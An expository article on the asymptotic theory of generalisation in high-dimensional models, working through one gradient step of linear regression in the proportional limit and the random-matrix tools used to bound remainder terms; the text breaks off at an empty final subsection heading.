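# Asymptotic expansions of training dynamics in high-dimensional models, and what they say about generalisation

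## Training error, test error and the proportional limit

High-dimensional learning theory is a branch of statistics and theoretical machine learning that studies how well large trained models do on data outside their training set. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the function fits a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the error on the examples changes with each weight and moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the error. A model overfits when it fits its examples closely but does badly on new ones, and much of the theory aims to predict how much overfitting to expect.

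For a long time, the standard theoretical approach to generalisation was to prove an upper bound on the error on new data that holds whatever the source of the data. Such bounds are often useless for neural networks with more weights than examples. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (Carleo, Cirac and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment that made this clear. State-of-the-art classification networks could fit randomly generated labels perfectly. A bound that has to cover that case cannot guarantee anything, even though the same networks do well on new data after training on the true labels.

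The alternative gives up generality by assuming a simple source of data, usually Gaussian, and derives a formula for the error itself after a given amount of training. The formula is exact only for infinitely large problems, but it can still be accurate for finite ones. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare this to the ideal gas law. Physicists derive that law for an infinite number of particles, yet it accurately describes real, finite amounts of gas.

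### The set-up

Take $n$ samples. Each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and its label is

$$y_i = \beta_\star \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta_\star$ is an unknown vector of squared length $r^2$ (the signal) and $\varepsilon_i$ is label noise with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The literature likes to describe $\beta_\star$ as a "teacher" and the model that has to recover it as a "student". The simplest student is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with $d$ weights. Stack the inputs as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is

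$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} X^\top (y - X w_t).$$

Two errors matter:

$$E_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2, \qquad E_{\text{test}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))^2\big].$$

The training error is an average over the samples that produced the weights. The test error is an expectation over a new sample, with the trained weights held fixed. Their difference, test minus training, is the generalisation gap. (Terminology varies here, and readers of the original papers should watch for it: Carleo and colleagues note that part of the literature uses "generalization error" for the test error and part of it for the gap.)

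For the linear student the test error has a closed form. Substituting the label gives $y - w\cdot x = (\beta_\star - w)\cdot x + \varepsilon$, and since the coordinates of $x$ are independent with variance one,

$$E_{\text{test}} = \|w - \beta_\star\|^2 + \tau^2.$$

No model can remove the $\tau^2$ term, so we measure generalisation here by the excess test error $\|w-\beta_\star\|^2$.

Real targets are seldom linear, and a slightly richer choice is the single-index target, $y = g(u \cdot x) + \varepsilon$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $g$ is any fixed function. The label depends on the input only through its projection on $u$. The linear teacher is the case $g(z) = rz$. Gaussian inputs make such targets tractable. If the student is $f(x) = \sigma(w\cdot x)$ for some activation function $\sigma$, the projections $w\cdot x$ and $u \cdot x$ are jointly normal, and their joint distribution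 depends on $w$ only through $\|w\|^2$ and $w\cdot u$. The test error therefore depends on the weights only through these two numbers, however many weights there are. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* reviews this reduction for the perceptron, the one-neuron network, and calls such numbers summary statistics. Networks with a hidden layer of $N$ neurons also start to beat methods that only reweight a fixed set of features when the target is single-index. Simon and colleagues point to proofs that such networks need fewer samples because they find the relevant direction.

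All of these errors are random, because the weights after $t$ steps depend on the random starting weights and on which samples arrived. A second run with new samples gives a different test error. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, identify another source of randomness, the noise from using a random part of the data at each step. An exact formula for a random quantity makes sense only if the quantity stops varying between runs as the problem grows. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging.

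### Why the dimension has to grow

Classical statistics holds $d$ fixed and sends $n$ to infinity. With ten weights and a million samples, for example, the fitted weights end up close to $\beta_\star$. Overfitting disappears in this limit, so we can't use it to explain overfitting.

The linear model shows how fast this happens. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derived both errors as functions of training time for large $n$ and $d$. Letting the time go to infinity in their formulas, with fewer weights than samples, and writing $\gamma = d/n$, gives

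$$E_{\text{train}} \to \tau^2(1-\gamma), \qquad E_{\text{test}} \to \frac{\tau^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

The fit absorbs a fraction $d/n$ of the noise, which flatters the training error and harms the test error. With $\tau^2 = 1$:

| $\gamma = d/n$ | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 9.90 |

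If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, every problem moves up this table and its gap tends to zero. If $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion, the problem stays in its row and its limiting gap does not change. For example, a model with half as many weights as samples overfits by about the same amount at any large size.

In the proportional limit, $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with $d/n \to \gamma$, and if the model has a hidden layer, its width $N$ grows in proportion too. This can be pictured as a sequence of ever larger learning problems with the same $r^2$ and $\tau^2$, rather than one problem that keeps receiving data. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) formalises this for the case of more weights than samples. It starts from one infinite array of independent, not necessarily Gaussian entries with mean zero, variance one and a bounded fourth moment, and uses the corner with $n$ rows and $d(n)$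 columns as the data matrix for size $n$.

The proportional limit is harder than the classical one because of the sample covariance of the inputs, $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X / n$, which governs every step of gradient descent. Its expected value is the identity $I$, and each entry is within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its expected value. For fixed $d$, this closeness is enough to justify replacing $\hat\Sigma$ by $I$. In the proportional limit it is not, because $\hat\Sigma$ and $I$ act very differently on some vectors even though their entries are close. *Applied Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes the action of matrices on vectors as the distinctive concern of the field. The eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ spread over the interval from $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ to $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$, with a density called the Marchenko–Pastur law. At $\gamma = 1/2$ the interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.91. The operator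 norm $\|A\|$ of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length one, and it equals the largest singular value, so $\|\hat\Sigma - I\|$ approaches about 1.91 as $n$ grows. The training inputs vary almost three times as much as the population along some directions, and hardly at all along others. Gradient descent is slow in the directions where they hardly vary, and the noise increases the test error most there.

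Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, begin their overview by contrasting a random vector with the average of its entries. A vector with $n$ independent entries of variance one lies about $\sqrt{n}$ from its mean, whereas the average of those entries is within order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its own mean. Similarly, a large random matrix does not converge in operator norm, but single numbers computed from it, such as training error and test error, typically do.

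### Convergence in probability, $O_P$ and $o_P$

A random quantity $Z_n$ settles to a constant $c$, or converges in probability to $c$, if for every $\epsilon > 0$ the probability that $|Z_n - c| > \epsilon$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. For example, the average of $n$ independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1 has variance $1/n$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average is more than 0.1 from zero is at most $100/n$, which is 1% at $n = 10{,}000$ and keeps shrinking as $n$ grows.

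Breheny's lecture notes *Modes of convergence* define two notations for the size of random terms. $Z_n = o_P(1)$ means that $Z_n$ tends to zero in probability, and $Z_n = o_P(a_n)$ means that $Z_n/a_n$ does. $Z_n = O_P(1)$ means that $Z_n$ is bounded in probability, that is, for any $\delta > 0$ there is an $M$ such that $|Z_n| > M$ with probability below $\delta$ for all large $n$. $Z_n = O_P(a_n)$ means that $Z_n/a_n$ is bounded in probability. A single noise term is $O_P(1)$. A sum of $n$ independent terms is $O_P(\sqrt n)$ if their mean is zero and $O_P(n)$ if it is not, because terms with mean zero partly cancel.

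The product of a bounded quantity and a vanishing one vanishes. A sum of vanishing terms also vanishes if the number of terms stays fixed, but in the proportional limit that number often grows. For example, each of the $n$ terms $\varepsilon_i^2/n$ is $o_P(1)$, but their sum tends to $\tau^2$.

A sequence can converge in probability without its means converging to the mean of the limit. In Breheny's example, $Z_n$ equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise. The probability that $Z_n$ is nonzero is $1/n$, so $Z_n$ tends to zero in probability, but its mean is $n \times 1/n = 1$ for every $n$. This cannot happen if a single random variable with finite mean bounds $|Z_n|$ for all $n$ (the dominated convergence theorem).

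A theorem that the test error converges in probability describes the typical run, but the average over runs needs a separate argument. For least squares with Gaussian inputs and $n = d+1$, for example, the test error is finite with probability one, but its mean over runs is infinite. Away from such cases, the typical run and the average agree well. Advani and colleagues compared their formulas with 20 simulated runs at $d = 300$, for $\gamma$ equal to 2, 1 and 1/2, and found excellent agreement for both errors throughout training.

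### The method in four steps

With this vocabulary the method is short to state.

1. Expand the error. Write the weights after $t$ steps in terms of the data, the noise and the starting weights, and substitute them into the training or test error. The result is a sum of terms.
2. Sort the terms by size, assigning each an order such as $O_P(1)$ or $O_P(n^{-1/2})$.
3. Prove that the small ones vanish, one by one and also when added up. The proofs mostly rest on variance calculations and operator-norm bounds.
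4. Solve for what remains. Sometimes this is an integral over the Marchenko–Pastur law, sometimes a small set of equations for the summary statistics.

An expansion in this literature usually means ordering terms by powers of $1/n$, or of the step size, and keeping only the first order or two. Bordelon and Pehlevan, for example, take a system of $m$ coupled variables driven by a random matrix and add one more variable. Each of the old variables shifts by an amount of order $m^{-1/2}$, plus a correction of order $m^{-1}$, which they drop. The $m$ shifts then feed back on the new variable. Their combined effect is of order one, so it stays in the equation, but its random fluctuation is of order $m^{-1/2}$ and is dropped.

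An expansion in the step size works the same way, with $\eta$ as the small quantity. At lowest order, gradient descent becomes a flow in continuous time, the version that Advani and colleagues solved. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) explains that at the next order, the discrete steps follow the flow of a slightly different loss, $L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$. The extra term penalises large gradients.

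An expansion truncated at leading order gives no information about the size of the remainder at a given $n$. A remainder proved to be $o_P(1)$ can still be large at $n = 300$.

### Where the method came from

Statistical physicists were the first to study these questions. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Gardner applied the replica trick, a non-rigorous way of averaging over random data, to simple networks. Others used it to compute learning curves, which give the typical training and test error as a function of the number of examples. According to Carleo and colleagues, this work peaked in the early 1990s and had rather little influence on machine learning, where theorists wanted guarantees for any distribution. Most of it concerned networks at the end of training. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, instead followed the error during training, using the same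 eigenvalue density as above, and found that the convergence time diverges as $n$ approaches $d$. Other physicists derived equations for two-layer networks that receive a new sample at every step, and *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* later proved that those equations are correct when the input dimension is large. Advani and colleagues returned to the linear calculation with deep learning in mind. They showed that overfitting is worst when weights and samples are equal in number, and that making a network larger can prevent it. Random matrix theory has since become a standard tool for such questions, and Liao and Mahoney extend it from linear models to networks with nonlinear activations.

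Huang and Deng's review, which describes the field as of 2026, covers random-matrix, mean-field and dynamical mean-field methods. It considers the peak in test error near $n = d$ rigorously understood for linear regression, random features (a network whose first layer stays at its random starting values) and kernel methods. Bordelon and Pehlevan extend the theory to deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and sample size are all comparable. Huang and Deng report that deep nonlinear networks still lack a complete theory of this peak, as well as a quantitative account, at realistic widths, of the transition from training that leaves the features nearly fixed to training that changes them.

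## A worked example: one gradient step in linear regression

A single step of gradient descent from zero is the simplest training run that uses all four steps of the method. Duraisamy (2024) studied this case in *Finite Sample Analysis and Bounds of Generalization Error of Gradient Descent* because transformers seem to imitate a gradient step on the examples in their prompt. It is also a good case to learn from because the mean test error has an exact formula at every finite $n$ and $d$.

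The data are as before: $y = X\beta_\star + \varepsilon$, with standard normal entries in $X$, $\|\beta_\star\|^2 = r^2$ and noise variance $\tau^2$. Starting from $w_0 = 0$, one step gives

$$w = \eta g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{n}X^\top y.$$

Each coordinate of $g$ is the average over the samples of one input coordinate times the label.

### Expanding the excess test error

Substituting the labels gives $g = \hat\Sigma\beta_\star + X^\top\varepsilon/n$, and the squared distance from $w$ to $\beta_\star$ splits into three terms:

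$$\|w-\beta_\star\|^2 = \underbrace{\|(I-\eta\hat\Sigma)\beta_\star\|^2}_{\text{signal}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{2\eta}{n}\,\beta_\star^\top(I-\eta\hat\Sigma)X^\top\varepsilon}_{\text{cross}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\|X^\top\varepsilon\|^2}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The signal term is the error that one step would leave if the labels had no noise. To evaluate it, note that rotating standard normal inputs does not change their distribution, so we can choose coordinates in which $\beta_\star$ points along the first axis. Then only the first column of $\hat\Sigma$ matters:

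$$\|(I-\eta\hat\Sigma)\beta_\star\|^2 = r^2(1-\eta\hat\Sigma_{11})^2 + \eta^2r^2\sum_{j=2}^{d}\hat\Sigma_{j1}^2.$$

The entry $\hat\Sigma_{11}$ is an average of $n$ squared standard normals, with mean 1 and variance $2/n$. Each of the other entries is an average of $n$ products of independent normals, with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. The mean of the signal term is therefore

$$r^2\Big[(1-\eta)^2 + \frac{2\eta^2}{n} + \frac{\eta^2(d-1)}{n}\Big] = r^2\Big[(1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{d+1}{n}\Big].$$

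Each coordinate of $X^\top\varepsilon/n$ has mean zero and variance $\tau^2/n$, and there are $d$ coordinates, so the noise term has mean $\eta^2\tau^2 d/n$.

The cross term has mean zero, because the noise is independent of $X$ and has mean zero. Its variance given $X$ is

$$\frac{4\eta^2\tau^2}{n}\;\beta_\star^\top(I-\eta\hat\Sigma)\,\hat\Sigma\,(I-\eta\hat\Sigma)\beta_\star.$$

The factor after $1/n$ stays bounded, since the operator norm of $\hat\Sigma$ tends to $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$. By Chebyshev's inequality the cross term is $O_P(n^{-1/2})$ and drops out of the limit. The signal and noise terms also fluctuate around their means by order $n^{-1/2}$, but their means are of order one, so they stay:

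$$\|w-\beta_\star\|^2 \;\to\; r^2(1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2\gamma\,(r^2+\tau^2) \quad\text{in probability.}$$

At finite $n$, with $\gamma$ equal to $d/n$ exactly, the mean excess test error is this limit plus $\eta^2r^2/n$. Duraisamy proves this exact formula. The correction is small, about 0.0017 when $n = 600$, $r^2 = 1$ and $\eta = 1$.

If $d$ stays fixed, $\hat\Sigma$ tends to $I$ and the weights tend to $\eta\beta_\star$, so the second term of the limit is absent and a step of size 1 recovers $\beta_\star$ exactly. In the proportional limit the second term remains and grows with the square of the step size. The two terms are the bias and the variance, as Bordelon and Pehlevan define them. The bias is the error of the average weights over many data sets, here $\eta\beta_\star$, and the variance is the remaining error. Averaging the weights of $m$ models trained on separate data sets would divide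 the second term by $m$ and leave the first unchanged.

The best step balances the two:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} = \frac{r^2}{r^2+\gamma(r^2+\tau^2)}, \qquad \text{excess test error} = r^2(1-\eta_{\text{best}}).$$

Take $\gamma = 0.5$, $r^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.25$, so there are twice as many samples as weights and the signal has four times the variance of the noise. The best step size is $1/1.625 = 0.615$, which reduces the excess test error from 1 to 0.385 and the test error to 0.635. At $\eta = 1$ the excess is 0.625, whereas fixed-$d$ reasoning would give 0.

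Training to convergence on the same data leaves an excess of $\tau^2\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 0.25$, so the first step achieves most of the reduction. With noisier labels, one step can leave a smaller excess than full training. At $\tau^2 = 1$, the best single step leaves 0.5 and full training leaves 1.

### Where the second term comes from

The $\tau^2$ in the second term is expected, but the $r^2$ is more surprising, because it means that one step makes errors of order one even when the labels have no noise.

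In the rotated coordinates the labels depend only on the first column of $X$ and on $\varepsilon$, so the other columns are independent of the labels. Given $y$, the coordinates $g_2, \dots, g_d$ are therefore independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $\|y\|^2/n^2$, which is close to $(r^2+\tau^2)/n$. They should be zero, but in the sample each irrelevant input coordinate has a slight chance correlation with the label. Variation in the label from the signal contributes to this error just as the noise does.

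Each of these errors is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and vanishes as $n$ grows. But there are $d-1$ of them, and their squares add up to about $\gamma(r^2+\tau^2)$. The first coordinate tends to $r$, so

$$\|g\|^2 = \frac{\|X^\top y\|^2}{n^2} \;\to\; r^2+\gamma(r^2+\tau^2).$$

In the example this is 1.625, whereas $\|\beta_\star\|^2$ is 1. The excess comes from components in directions unrelated to $\beta_\star$, and no choice of step size can remove them. The best step only reaches the point nearest to $\beta_\star$ on the line through $g$.

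When $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, each coordinate of $g$ converges to the matching coordinate of $\beta_\star$, but the vector $g$ does not converge to $\beta_\star$. For example, if $n = 600$, $d = 300$ and the signal is spread evenly over the coordinates, each coefficient has size $1/\sqrt{300} = 0.058$ and a typical error of $\sqrt{1.25/600} = 0.046$. If $n$ and $d$ both double, the coefficients and the errors shrink by the same factor, so the relative error does not change. If only $n$ grows, the relative error shrinks because the coefficients stay the same size.

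The same effect is well known in compressed sensing, the problem of recovering a vector with few non-zero entries from fewer measurements than entries. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) describes how multiplying noiseless measurements by the transposed measurement matrix gives the true vector plus what looks like independent Gaussian noise, with variance equal to the squared length of the vector divided by $n$. This is the variance above with $\tau^2 = 0$. When most of the true entries are zero, an algorithm can remove most of the error by setting the small entries of the result to zero. This does not work when the signal is spread over all the coordinates.

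Dicker (2012), in *Residual variance and the signal-to-noise ratio in high-dimensional linear models*, cites a proof that when $d/n$ stays positive, no estimator, whether one gradient step or something more sophisticated, brings the squared error to zero for every signal and noise level within fixed bounds. However, $r^2$ and $\tau^2$ can still be estimated. Since $\|y\|^2/n$ tends to $r^2+\tau^2$, subtracting $\gamma$ times it from $\|g\|^2$ leaves $r^2$ in the limit. Dicker builds estimators this way that work even for $d > n$, and shows that their errors are of order $n^{-1/2}$.

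Duraisamy assumes that a practitioner does not know the signal-to-noise ratio, and suggests leaving the noise out of the formula for the best step. In the example, this gives $\eta = 0.667$ and raises the excess only from 0.385 to 0.389. One could instead use Dicker's estimators to calculate the best step from the data.

All of this assumes that the input coordinates are uncorrelated. With correlated inputs, $\|g\|^2$ also depends on how $\beta_\star$ is oriented relative to the covariance. When Dicker tested an adjusted estimator with $d = 3000$ on correlated inputs that violated its assumptions, its average estimate of the noise variance was about $-0.57$, while the true value was 1.

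The picture of $d-1$ independent errors also shows how much single runs vary. At $\eta = 1$ the variance of the excess test error is, to leading order,

$$\frac{2\gamma(1+\gamma)(r^2+\tau^2)^2}{n}.$$

For the example at $n = 600$, this is a standard deviation between runs of 0.06 around 0.625, which is much larger than the correction of 0.0017 to the mean. The variance that Duraisamy derives, by contrast, does not vanish in the proportional limit, because it is the variance of the squared error on a single random test input. That error is roughly the square of a normal variable, so its variance stays at twice the square of its mean however large the problem is. The same is true of the error behind the paper's probability bounds. For noiseless labels, $\eta = 1$ and large $d$, the bound that holds with probability 95% is about seven times the mean, and more data at the same $\gamma$ does not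 bring it closer.

### The training error and the gap

Expanding the training error in the same way gives

$$E_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\|y-\eta Xg\|^2 = \frac{\|y\|^2}{n} - 2\eta\|g\|^2 + \eta^2 g^\top\hat\Sigma g.$$

The first two terms have known limits. The third contains $\beta_\star^\top\hat\Sigma^3\beta_\star$, a noise part, and a cross term that vanishes as before. For standard normal inputs the direction of $\beta_\star$ has no special relation to the eigenvectors of $\hat\Sigma$, so $\beta_\star^\top\hat\Sigma^k\beta_\star$ tends to $r^2$ times the average of the $k$-th powers of the eigenvalues. For $k = 1, 2, 3$ the limiting averages are

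$$1, \qquad 1+\gamma, \qquad 1+3\gamma+\gamma^2,$$

which are the first three moments of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Dicker lists the exact finite-size versions, which differ from these by terms of order $1/n$. The noise part of $g^\top\hat\Sigma g$ has mean $\tau^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^2)/n$ given $X$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, and it tends to $\tau^2\gamma(1+\gamma)$. Collecting everything,

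$$E_{\text{train}} \to r^2\big[1-2\eta(1+\gamma)+\eta^2(1+3\gamma+\gamma^2)\big] + \tau^2\big[1-2\eta\gamma+\eta^2\gamma(1+\gamma)\big].$$

Subtracting this from the limit of the test error, $r^2(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2\gamma(r^2+\tau^2)+\tau^2$, gives the generalisation gap:

$$E_{\text{test}}-E_{\text{train}} \to r^2\big[2\eta\gamma-\eta^2(2\gamma+\gamma^2)\big] + \tau^2\big[2\eta\gamma-\eta^2\gamma^2\big].$$

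Every term contains a factor $\gamma$, so with fixed $d$ the gap vanishes. For the running example the limits are:

| Step size $\eta$ | Excess test error | Test error | Training error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.602 | 0.852 | 0.621 | 0.230 |
| 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.656 | 0.359 | 0.297 |
| 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.635 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.938 | −0.063 |

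In the last row, the training error is higher than the test error because the step overshoots. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the eigenvalues reach 2.91, so with $\eta = 1$ the step overshoots badly along the top eigenvectors. The training inputs vary most in these directions, so the overshoot contributes more to the training error than to the test error. The gap between the two errors is zero before training and again near $\eta = 0.95$, so a small gap does not indicate a good model here.

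There is a more direct way to see why the gap exists. After the step, the prediction on the training input $x_i$ is $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j (x_i\cdot x_j)\,y_j$. The term with $j = i$ is the sample's own label multiplied by $\eta\|x_i\|^2/n$, which is close to $\eta\gamma$. A new input has no such term. Taking it out changes the training residual $e_i = y_i - x_i\cdot w$ to $e_i+\eta\gamma y_i$, and the average squared residual rises by

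$$2\eta\gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_ie_i + \eta^2\gamma^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i^2.$$

This tends to exactly the gap above. At the best step the two parts are 0.154 and 0.118, which add up to 0.272.

Taking out each sample's own contribution amounts to leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains the model $n$ times, each time leaving out one sample and testing on it. Generalised cross-validation, a popular shortcut, trains once and divides the training error by a correction factor, which for one gradient step tends to $(1-\eta\gamma)^2$. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that for many small steps, generalised cross-validation gives the wrong test error in the proportional limit at almost every stopping time, while leave-one-out converges to the true test error along the whole training path. In the example,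 generalised cross-validation is already wrong after one step. It gives 0.756 at the best step size, where the test error is 0.635, and 3.75 at $\eta = 1$, where the test error is 0.875.

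## How remainder terms are shown to vanish

For one gradient step in linear regression, a single variance calculation showed that the only remainder term vanishes. In longer training runs and nonlinear models, the remainders are vectors, matrices or sums over thousands of steps, and they often depend on the same data as the terms that are kept. Most proofs still rely on the same few tools.

### Mean-and-variance bounds

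Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative random quantity $Z$ is at least $a$ by $\mathbb{E}[Z]/a$, because otherwise values of $a$ or more would alone push the mean above $\mathbb{E}[Z]$. Chebyshev's inequality applies Markov's inequality to the squared deviation from the mean, which bounds the probability of a deviation of $a$ or more by the variance divided by $a^2$.

If a remainder has three pieces and their total exceeds $\epsilon$, at least one piece exceeds $\epsilon/3$. By the union bound, the probability that the total exceeds $\epsilon$ is therefore at most the sum of the three probabilities that a piece exceeds $\epsilon/3$. This sum is small if each probability is small. With $n$ pieces, each probability has to be well below $1/n$ to keep the sum small, and Chebyshev's inequality often gives only a bound of order $1/n$.

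### Quadratic forms concentrate around the trace

Many remainders contain an expression $x^\top A x$, where $x$ is an input vector and $A$ a matrix. If the entries of $x$ are independent with mean zero and variance one, and $A$ is fixed, then $x^\top A x$ is close to $\mathrm{tr}\,A$. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) sketches the reason by splitting the double sum. The diagonal terms $A_{ii}x_i^2$ have means that add up to the trace, and the off-diagonal terms $A_{ij}x_ix_j$ have mean zero and mostly cancel. For standard normal entries and symmetric $A$ the variance is $2\|A\|_F^2$, where the Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the operator norm of $A$ stays bounded, this variance is at most of order $d$, so

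$$\frac{1}{n}x^\top A x = \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{tr}\,A + O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

With $A = I$ and $d = 300$, the squared length of an input is 300 give or take 24.5, or about 8%. At $d = 30{,}000$ the spread is 0.8%. The one-step calculation relied on this shrinking relative spread when it replaced $\|x_i\|^2/n$ by $\gamma$.

A proof usually needs the approximation for all $n$ samples at once, and here Chebyshev's inequality falls just short. It allows each sample a failure probability of order $1/n$, and $n$ of those add up to a constant. The Hanson–Wright inequality closes the gap for sub-Gaussian entries, meaning entries whose tails are no heavier than those of some normal variable. Ziemann (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of The Hanson-Wright Inequality*, gives a short proof with explicit constants. For standard normal entries,

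$$P\big(|x^\top A x - \mathrm{tr}\,A| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\Big(-\min\Big\{\frac{t^2}{80\,\|A\|_F^2},\ \frac{t}{24\,\|A\|}\Big\}\Big).$$

For a deviation proportional to $n$, the right-hand side falls exponentially in $n$, so it still tends to zero when multiplied by $n$. At ordinary sizes, however, the bound can be useless. For $d = n$, $\|A\| = 1$ and a deviation of $0.1n$, it is $2e^{-n/8000}$ in the worst case, which exceeds 1 at $n = 600$, where Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.33. The union bound over all samples drops below 1 only at about $n = 100{,}000$.

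### Why the vector must be independent of the matrix

If $A$ depends on $x$, the approximation can fail. With $A = xx^\top/\|x\|^2$, the trace is 1, but $x^\top A x = \|x\|^2$, which is about $d$. Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limits of stochastic gradient descent*, points out that this happens when training draws repeatedly from a stored data set. No concentration bound can then hold for every matrix, since the matrix might be the outer product of a stored sample with itself, so Paquette imposes conditions on the data matrix instead.

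Ridge regression shows how to repair the problem. It minimises $\frac1n\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$, where the penalty $\lambda > 0$ discourages large weights, and its solution is $w = GX^\top y/n$ with $G = (\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The formulas for its errors contain $x_i^\top G x_i/n$, and $G$ depends on $x_i$. Let $G_{-i}$ be the same matrix calculated without sample $i$. The two differ by a matrix of rank one, and a standard formula for such changes (Sherman–Morrison), which *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024) uses in this form, gives

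$$\frac{1}{n}x_i^\top G x_i = \frac{q_i}{1+q_i}, \qquad q_i = \frac{1}{n}x_i^\top G_{-i}x_i.$$

Since $x_i$ and $G_{-i}$ are independent, $q_i$ is close to $\mathrm{tr}\,G_{-i}/n$. Putting the sample back changes this normalised trace by less than $1/(\lambda n)$. The dependence now appears in the explicit factor $1/(1+q_i)$.

As $\lambda$ goes to zero with $\gamma = 0.5$, the identity gives $x_i^\top Gx_i/n \approx 1/2$. Ignoring the dependence between $x_i$ and $G$ would omit the factor and give $\mathrm{tr}\,G/n$, which tends to $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 1$. We can check the value 1/2 without probability, since the $n$ values of $x_i^\top Gx_i/n$ add up to exactly $d$ at $\lambda = 0$, and their average is $d/n = 0.5$. The same factor relates a training sample's residual to the residual it would have had if training had left it out. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the training residuals are half as large,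 so the training error is a quarter of the test error, which agrees with the earlier formulas $\tau^2(1-\gamma)$ and $\tau^2/(1-\gamma)$.

Removing a coordinate works in the same way. In least squares, the error of the fitted weight $w_j$ has variance $\tau^2$ divided by the squared length of the component of column $j$ of $X$ orthogonal to the other $d-1$ columns. That squared length is a quadratic form in column $j$, with a matrix that depends only on the other columns and has trace $n-d+1$. Each weight's error variance is therefore about $\tau^2/(n-d)$, and these sum to an excess test error of $\tau^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

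Each sample $x_i$ is independent of its own matrix $A_i$, but $A_i$ contains all the other samples, so the errors $x_i^\top A_i x_i - \mathrm{tr}\,A_i$ depend on one another. A proof that averages these errors over all $i$ therefore needs a further argument to show that they cancel. Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, give a counterexample to an averaging lemma that Rubio and Mestre published in 2011, and use the particular structure of the matrices $G_{-i}$ to prove that the errors do cancel for them.

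A researcher can also avoid the issue by changing the training procedure. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) trains the first layer of a network on one set of samples and fits the second layer on a new set, because the trained first layer depends on the old samples. The resulting theorem covers only networks trained on split data.

### Small entries and small operator norm

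In the proportional limit, a matrix cannot be dropped just because all its entries tend to zero. The table lists four matrices with $n = 10{,}000$ rows and $d = 5{,}000$ columns.

| Matrix | Size of the largest entry | Operator norm |
|---|---|---|
| One entry of $1/\sqrt n$, the rest zero | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Independent random signs times $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.01 | about 1.71 |
| Every entry equal to $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.01 | 70.7 |
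| Every entry equal to $1/n$ | 0.0001 | 0.71 |

A typical case is a matrix of random signs scaled by $1/\sqrt n$. Multiplying it by a fixed unit vector gives $n$ coordinates, each with variance $1/n$, so the result has length about one. The largest length any unit vector can produce is about $1+\sqrt\gamma$. This does not shrink as $n$ and $d$ grow together, even though every entry goes to zero, so the matrix has to stay in the expansion. If the entries all have the same sign, the matrix cannot be dropped even if they have size $1/n$. A bound on the entries alone justifies dropping a matrix only when it shows that they are smaller than order $1/n$.

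*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network in which each hidden neuron starts with a random weight vector of length one in $d$ dimensions. A typical weight has size $1/\sqrt d$, but the whole weight matrix has operator norm of order one, so the starting weights stay in the formulas. The analysis drops a remainder that is small in operator norm, such as the error in replacing the network's gradient by a matrix of rank one.

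Whether a remainder is small depends on the scale it is compared with. A feature matrix, which lists the outputs of $N$ hidden neurons for $n$ samples, typically has operator norm of order $\sqrt n$ before training. Moniri and colleagues expand the trained feature matrix $F$ as $F_\ell+\Delta$, where $F_\ell$ collects the terms they keep, and prove that $\|\Delta\| = o(\sqrt n)$ with probability tending to one. The remainder $\Delta$ may therefore grow with $n$, but more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

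### Effect on the ridge solution and on singular vectors

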